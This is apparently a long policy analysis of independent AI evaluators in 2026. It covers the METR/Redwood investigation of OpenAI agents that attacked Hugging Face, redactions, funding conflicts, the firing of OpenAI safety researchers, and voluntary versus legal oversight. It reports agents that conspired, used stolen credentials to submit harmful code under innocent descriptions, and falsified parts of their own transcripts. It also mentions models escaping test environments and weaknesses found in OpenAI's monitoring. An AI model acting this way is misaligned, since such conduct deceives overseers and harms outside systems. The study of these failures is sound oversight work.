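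OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts and invited the investigators back for another two days in mid-August. The new set overlapped with the old one, and together they covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. The investigators learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if a command had produced a result that it hadn't. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples were small tests, but if the investigation had ended on schedule, the investigators would have missed them and treated the transcripts as more reliable than they were.

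OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation twice and collecting the missing data while its own inquiry was still under way. METR's right to describe the limits of its evidence probably helped, because without the extra transcripts OpenAI would have faced a public report that investigators had seen less than a third of what happened.

### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. The investigation did not cover why OpenAI's safeguards had failed, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's response was adequate. It also covered events only up to 13 July, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, though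 agents later broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. The report therefore gives useful information about the agents but little about how well OpenAI had supervised them.

The investigators couldn't run new experiments on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

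The investigators also couldn't read the material they received. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over 1,000 pages. These agents overlooked data and made things up. One summary did not plainly say that an agent had behaved maliciously when it used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

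The first independent investigation of AI agents conspiring relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers in the conspiracy. This further limited the investigation, because the model might have lied to protect other agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They spot-checked what they could, and they are probably right that nobody could have read so much material by hand in six days.

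OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also removed some information about how the main model was trained and used. METR was free to say whether anything important was missing, and it said that nothing was, apart from the omissions noted in the report.

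OpenAI commented on more than confidential information. The investigators sent it six drafts in three weeks, and it replied four times with feedback or redactions. In response, they made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Such comments often make a report more accurate. But METR admits in a footnote that it also worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims. The admission is honest but quite damaging, because readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher. It is hard to blame METR, since an evaluator without legal powers needs a company's permission to investigate it.

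Cotra was blunter in her own post on Planned Obsolescence, where she called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a much broader judgement than any of the seven questions required.

After the breach, OpenAI isolated its riskier research more strictly, restricted agents' internet access, expanded the monitoring of their reasoning and began training them to stop when a task is impossible, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*. It is unclear how much of this was due to the outside investigators. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says only that their work informed the company's own analysis, and that OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR didn't assess the changes, because they were outside the scope of its review.

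### A private report of 61 pages

Researchers from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026, overlapping with this investigation. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system, and OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected safeguards in use.

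OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in late October, more than two months after the test ended. CNA reported that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators also had not checked the repairs. Some secrecy about a monitor's weaknesses is easy to justify, but evaluators can still say that something is missing, as METR did for the Hugging Face report. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future, and OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo lets Apollo explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

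### Biology tests and the first embedded teams

SecureBio has tested models in a separate series of short engagements. In April 2026 it had eight days to test two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. According to SecureBio, the model scored higher than every human expert on tests of specialist knowledge, though the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio's later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to replace a version that helped people evade DNA screening, which is the clearest case of an outside test changing a product.

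SecureBio's pilot review of an Anthropic risk report went beyond testing a model, because SecureBio saw non-public data and could ask the company follow-up questions, much as METR had in 2025. But Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, though it gave outsiders a near-final version to assess for other dangers, such as acting autonomously, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong. The critique also argues that Anthropic may have underestimated the model by giving it too little computing power on one biology test. This criticism relies on figures Anthropic had published, so outsiders can find faults without special access when a company publishes enough detail.

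Anthropic also had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of its August 2026 risk report. It gave the model access to its internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out, misrepresented or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It began by acknowledging a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was judging Anthropic's assessment of Claude. The review can't count as external oversight, but the question was a good one, and a human evaluator with the same access and more time could give a more credible answer.

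METR's embedded team at Anthropic could do that. Neither it nor Apollo's team at OpenAI seems to have published findings yet. That isn't suspicious, because METR took almost ten weeks to review one report in 2025.

### Why access widened

Outsiders saw much more in 2026 than they had a year earlier, but they didn't steadily gain more freedom to publish it.

| Review | Time | Most sensitive evidence | Company's control over the text |
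|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI test each other | Early summer 2025 | The rival's public models, with some safeguards off | Each company wrote its own report |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report | Ten weeks, August to October 2025 | Unredacted report and internal evidence | Anthropic checked for secrets; METR judged its redactions in public |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Three weeks, July and August 2026 | Internal code and documents | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not reveal this independently |
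| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face breach | Six days on site, July and August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning | OpenAI could redact; METR could say whether anything important was missing |

OpenAI answered an assurance checklist when METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that the answers made METR more confident in its results. METR then took a similar checklist to Anthropic. The practice spread between the two rivals because they used the same evaluator. In its public report on GPT-5, METR redacted details of the checklist, some of the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR publicly listed these redactions and said that none had affected the conclusions.

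Redwood had also worked with OpenAI before the breach, when OpenAI showed it a draft about having accidentally graded models on their written reasoning, the same kind of training pressure that METR had asked Anthropic about. OpenAI changed the draft to address the most important criticisms, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The monitoring test began the day OpenAI told the public about Hugging Face. The public outcry can't have prompted the test, because arranging for outsiders to read internal code must take some time.

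The breach explains why OpenAI agreed within eight days to an investigation of its agents' conduct. Anthropic also turned to METR after its own models escaped from test environments, and halted its hacking tests on 30 July, according to Forkast. Both companies needed a credible investigator for an embarrassing incident, and METR was an obvious choice because both had worked with it before.

Competition had much less to do with it. All the reviews in the table took place before the September 2026 pledges, so the companies were not trying to match each other's promises about employee-like access. Rivalry may have encouraged Anthropic to accept an investigation once OpenAI had, but the incidents alone could explain that. A company that competes on access can still withdraw it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* praises Anthropic for giving selected companies and agencies early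 access to Mythos, its model capable of hacking, but calls this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic left out the UK AI Security Institute.

Competition most clearly affected what the public could read. Anthropic withheld details of its training partly because rivals could use them, and OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR accepted Anthropic's reasons and still told readers where the gaps were, so commercial secrets needn't prevent a useful report. But as a company's lead becomes more valuable, the company can plausibly call more of an evaluator's evidence secret.

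## Can evaluators be independent of the companies that admit them?

METR takes no money from OpenAI, yet it admitted that the hope of future invitations had influenced how it drafted its Hugging Face report. Refusing a company's money removes one threat to an evaluator's independence, but the company still decides which evaluators to let in, how long they stay and which employees may talk to them. It can also offer the evaluators jobs later.

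### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it at first, and the number had passed 200 by mid-October. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". A frontier company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
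2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints. It should encourage them to say where they disagree with each other or with its own staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and companies should limit non-disclosure agreements and redactions.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators who choose a reasonable method or reach an unflattering conclusion.
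5. Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The second condition is less obvious than the others but may matter as much. If a company has three evaluators instead of one, readers can compare a lenient report with stricter ones.

Many of the signers work for organisations that would do the evaluating, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they were partly setting the rules for their own work. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, heads governance at Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as an assessor. But the signers also include academics such as Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. People with such different concerns would be unlikely to agree on terms that served only a few evaluators.

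Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter came out. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies, so the partnership seems to fail the first condition, unless that business is too small to count as "significant".

### Who pays

Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron are the standard warning about auditors who depend on their clients. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Its conflict of interest came largely from the other work it sold to Enron, which is why the letter covers other business as well as payment for the evaluation.

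Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, or an average of $200 million a year each. Accenture's annual revenue is roughly $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of that revenue. Accenture could afford to lose that money, but it might be more reluctant to lose its other business with Anthropic, or the chance to sell evaluations to the rest of the industry after investing $1 billion of its own.

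METR relies on donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by frontier company employees. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In September 2026, Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that METR had announced $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. Protos doubled this to get an annual figure of $142 million, which may be misleading because donors often spread a commitment over several years.

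METR's main shortage is now people rather than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. METR still accepts significant free use of the companies' models. It could remove that conflict of interest by paying for the models itself, but it would then have less to spend on staff.

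Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. Apollo follows this approach in its pilot at OpenAI, which OpenAI pays for. Fees would let the field grow faster than donations could, but a company that provides most of an evaluator's fees can put it out of business.

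Anthropic agrees that its current arrangement with Accenture is not ideal. It told AFP that it would fund the work directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources" (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework Anthropic published in June.

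| Source of money | Example | Amount | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | METR | $71 million in new commitments over six months | The donors |
| The company under evaluation | Accenture at Anthropic | At least $1 billion expected from each company over five years | Anthropic |
| Pooled or government funds | Anthropic's long-term preference | No settled system | The fund's managers or a government |

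Pooled funding separates what a company pays from what it thinks of the evaluator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one company. A harsh report on that company puts 40% of the evaluator's income at risk. If five companies instead each had to pay $2 million into a fund, and the fund's managers hired the evaluator, the criticized company would still owe its $2 million after the report.

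Koivula and Tlaie describe an early version of such a scheme. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into TÜV, which now certifies vehicles and medical devices. Because the association insured the boilers it inspected, it presumably stood to lose money if it passed a dangerous one, whereas an AI evaluator that passes a dangerous model loses only its reputation.

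### Who can end the arrangement

Pooled money would not help an evaluator whom the company refuses to admit. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the company. The essay came out a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, so METR now has more freedom than Gyges expected, although Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

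If Anthropic expelled METR after a damaging report, METR could say so publicly and journalists would notice, which would embarrass Anthropic. The risk of such publicity protects a well-known evaluator in the middle of an engagement much better than a small one whose contract has run out. OpenAI's November agreements last only weeks or months, so the company could decline to renew one without explaining why.

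A longer contract would reduce this pressure. If a company admitted an evaluator for three years and agreed in advance on the few grounds for ending the contract early, the evaluator could publish several reports before it had to worry about renewal. The company would find it harder to remove an incompetent evaluator, so the grounds would have to include poor work and leaks. Somebody other than the company would need to judge whether those grounds applied.

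### Friends, donors and future employers

Evaluators and AI companies have many personal connections. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

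METR had already disclosed some of these ties. Gyges quotes its statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that financial auditing has stricter rules, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes the broader complaint that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much work on AI risk. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight,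 previously advised OpenAI and worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies had funded the groups that inspected those companies.

The most widely read accusation came in September 2026, when the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged on X that the Anthropic stake of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helps to fund METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. The post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos, which reported the claim without checking it, cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had donated up to 0.8% of Anthropic to a nonprofit vehicle. A stake of 0.8% would have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation.

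But the public evidence doesn't show that this money reached METR. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing does not name Anthropic. METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although it ends with "many others". Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit.

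METR's indirect ties might affect its judgement in either direction. A donor who holds Anthropic shares would prefer good news about Anthropic, while a donor or evaluator who fears an AI catastrophe has a reason to look hard for danger. METR's record doesn't suggest that it goes easy on companies, since its Hugging Face report seriously embarrassed OpenAI and its 2025 review corrected Anthropic's own account of its training. A more likely problem is that evaluators with similar beliefs will examine the same few risks and neglect others. The letter's second condition would help if companies chose evaluators with a real range of views.

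Bak-Coleman makes a stronger argument that independence also depends on what outsiders can reasonably believe. He quotes METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in an assessment if METR published its staff's conflicts in full. A marriage to a board member would probably fail that test even if it did not influence the work. METR could handle such a case by assigning someone else, which is easier now that it works with several companies.

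Job offers are harder to manage because they may come years later. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Koivula and Tlaie add that new evaluators may still own shares they can't yet sell in a former employer. According to Curi, companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees make good evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A general ban would worsen METR's existing staff shortage. A narrower rule could stop people from evaluating a recent employer while letting them examine its rivals.

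A company can also try to buy its evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired. But an evaluator that knows a client might pay billions for it has an unusually strong reason to please that client. The letter says a frontier company should not own its evaluators, but it has no rule about offers to buy them.

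### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator with secure funding and no personal ties still depends on the company's employees for information. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about contact with outsiders. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October, when OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators over the access Altman had promised. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

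The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. The three had warned inside OpenAI that new model designs might do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make misbehaviour harder to catch. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build such models. Balesni sent it to an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, and later wrote a similar proposal. He says that he removed company secrets from it before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised the conversation.

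On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

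Two of the researchers say OpenAI gave contact with evaluators or other outside safety groups as the reason:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints.
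- Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

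OpenAI says that the three people it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It told NPR that they had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the firings. It denied punishing anybody for raising safety concerns, and said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had sent to its safety leaders.

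The public record doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak believes OpenAI fired them for helping METR or for their warnings, but nobody has shown this. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets. Disappearing messages make a leak harder to rule out, though Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley. METR declined to comment on the firings and has since hired Greenblatt.

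Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This is limited evidence about how OpenAI's staff feel, because both are in a dispute with the company and Korbak was relaying what others told him.

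Even so, the firings could discourage informants whether or not they were justified. Employees know that OpenAI dismissed the person whose job was to talk to METR, but not what he did wrong, so the safest response is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI had already fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

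OpenAI could reduce this fear, without discussing the three cases, by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators and through which channels. Korbak has asked for such rules. They would also protect the company, since an employee who ignored a clear rule could hardly claim to have misunderstood it. In their letter, the evaluators ask companies to allow private conversations with staff and not to retaliate against evaluators, but they don't ask them to protect the employees who speak.

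The three researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back completely, since it signed a new agreement with METR in November. But in the same month OpenAI limited what Apollo may publish from conversations with staff, which gives nervous employees less reason to risk talking.

### A trial with pollution auditors

Nobody has run an experiment on how to make AI evaluators more independent, but economists have run one on pollution auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different system over two years with 473 factories.

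They chose about half of the factories at random to stay under the old rules. For the others, they changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same pollution again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

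Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories improved most.

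This is much stronger evidence than Enron, because the researchers assigned the new rules to factories at random. They introduced the rules as a package, so the trial can't show which one mattered most. But it does show that how auditors are chosen and paid can affect both what they report and what the companies they audit do.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy for AI, and Anthropic already says it wants something like it. Re-checks are also feasible, since a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, or read some of the same transcripts and see whether it reached the same conclusions. Accuracy bonuses would suit only tests with a clear right answer. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model might sabotage its developer, there is no measurement to show which one deserves the bonus.

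Random assignment would be difficult because the few dozen AI evaluators have different specialities, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same measurements. Assigning SecureBio's biology tests to Transluce, for example, would not be useful. Random assignment might work for standard tests that several organisations can run.

Evaluators could use chance in other ways, however. They could choose at random which training records to inspect, so that the company couldn't prepare only the best ones. They could also interview randomly chosen staff in private. If an evaluator interviews 40 employees this way and then reports that managers ignored a warning, the company will find it hard to work out which of them disclosed this. After the firings at OpenAI, informants might value being hard to identify more than a promise of protection.

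Other features of the trial have no equivalent in AI. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding them, which probably explains much of why the factories cleaned up once the auditors became honest. AI companies, by contrast, set most of their own thresholds. There are also too few frontier companies to repeat the experiment. A trial with three companies under new rules and three under the old ones could easily give a misleading result by chance.

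### Bargaining power or shopping around

Competition between AI companies could make evaluators more independent. Several companies have promised outside scrutiny, but few organisations have the skill and reputation to make it credible. METR can turn down one company's terms and still have work at another, and it doesn't need fees from any of them. Once Anthropic had given METR the right to publish without approval, METR could ask OpenAI for the same right. The evaluators' letter adds to this pressure, because a company can't play evaluators off against one another if they all insist on the same conditions.

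The opposite worry is that companies will shop around for lenient evaluators. A company that dislikes METR's terms can look for an organisation that asks for less, and an evaluator that needs work may lower its demands to get it. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies, with no uniform rules to correct it. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, both of which would make shopping around harder.

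There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has chosen an evaluator for its leniency. Both have chosen METR, an odd choice for a company that wants an easy review. But the evaluators' shared position on access has already weakened. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff were among the letter's first signers. Two months later, both organisations accepted access at OpenAI that fell well short of the letter's fifth condition, so OpenAI now knows that respected evaluators will work with less access than their stated minimum.

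Companies will also have more evaluators to choose from. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies, and that the alternatives include businesses that already test AI for clients. Accenture, for example, could supply far more staff than METR can. If companies respond to criticism of METR's friendships by replacing it with contractors, the new evaluators may do much more business with those companies than METR does, even if they have fewer friends there.

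Whether evaluators keep their bargaining power depends on whether people can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. Under the old rules in Gujarat, a false report met the audit requirement as well as an honest one, so a factory had little reason to pay for an honest audit. The White House accord has a similar weakness, because it doesn't specify how independent an evaluator must be. For now, the journalists, researchers and employees who follow AI safety closely respect METR, which gives companies a reason to accept its terms. But customers and investors who see only that a company has had an "independent evaluation" give the company no reason to choose METR over a more lenient firm.

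## Do voluntary promises help or delay binding oversight?

A law could settle much of what evaluators and companies now bargain over, including who may inspect a frontier company and what happens when an inspector finds a problem. The companies' promises could make such a law easier to pass, or they could lead politicians to think it is unnecessary. Events in the United States in 2026 provided some evidence for both.

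### How a promise can help a law

Voluntary promises give lawmakers something to copy. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies had been writing these documents for two years, so legislators could see that the requirement was workable. The office of state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, wrote in a press release that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

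A second way a promise can help is by giving a company a reason to want a "level playing field". A company that already bears the cost of a framework and outside tests gains if a law imposes that cost on its competitors too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. It may have done so out of conviction, but it also stood to benefit from the law.

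However, a law based on voluntary promises will tend to require what companies already find comfortable. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, which the company wrote and can change.

Companies can also ask for a promise to count as compliance. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf about whether companies that had joined federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state law. SB 53 was before the legislature at the time. OpenAI's testing agreement with the federal government was voluntary, so this approach could have let a promise substitute for a legal duty.

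In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people can sue AI developers over disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would be protected if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI already publishes reports of this kind, so it stood to gain legal protection for something it was doing anyway. An AI safety bill that a company endorses may shield the company rather than constrain it.

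### How a promise can forestall a law

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett described the opposite effect in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law, which costs them time and money. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. A law would be worth 10 points to citizens, and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If companies do nothing, citizens campaign and come out 6 points ahead.
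2. Companies foresee this and adopt voluntary measures worth 7 points to citizens. The measures cost the companies less than the law would.
3. A law would now add only 3 points, which is less than the 4 it would cost to campaign. Citizens stay at home, and there is no law.

To prevent a law, companies have to offer citizens at least 6 points in this example, which is the law's value minus the cost of campaigning for it. The public can gain from such a deal. Citizens end up with 7 points instead of 6 because nobody had to campaign, and Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which everybody is better off. They also found that American companies reduced their toxic releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

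Citizens in this example know what the voluntary measures are worth, but with AI they mostly don't, because outsiders can't check many of the promises. If the companies' measures look worth 7 but are worth only 2, citizens give up a law that would have left them with 6 and end up with 2. So preventing a law is much more harmful when nobody can verify the promise that replaced it.

The model also implies that companies can offer less where laws are harder to pass. If campaigning used up 9 points, voluntary measures worth just over 1 point would be enough. A company that made a promise in order to avoid a law also has less reason to keep it once the law becomes less likely. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause after American politics had turned towards growth, which fits this prediction. But the company gave a different reason, arguing that pausing alone would do little good.

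### Washington chooses promises

Congress has struggled to pass an AI law, and the Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

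An early draft had allowed the government 90 days, and technology companies had pushed for 14. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that Altman said the final version "gets the balance right" and that Google and Anthropic also praised it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it a step in the right direction in the same article, but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. The companies had influenced the terms of the test, even though taking part was voluntary.

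The White House accord followed on 29 September. The White House announced it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* explains. Both names appear in reports, though hardly anybody uses the formal one.

Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to establish:

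1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
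4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The third commitment is narrow because each company decides what its controls are intended to do. An auditor could therefore find that weak controls are operating as intended. Amodei's September pledge went further. His evaluators were to verify safety practices and publish their findings, while the accord contains no commitment to publish anything.

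Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor. If the auditor finds a problem, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the public may never hear about it.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", although the document commits six companies to outside audits. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

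### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, met the six companies, and the White House published a set of deadlines. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

| By the end of | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
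| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt basic internal rules that the controls must meet |
| January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The deadlines remain voluntary, and Stan notes that none of them sets a date for the auditors to finish. The companies will also hire their auditors up to a month before they need to have the standards the auditors would presumably check. A board committee could therefore review compliance on 31 January without any outside findings. The White House statement quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* says only that the companies "will aim" to hold that meeting.

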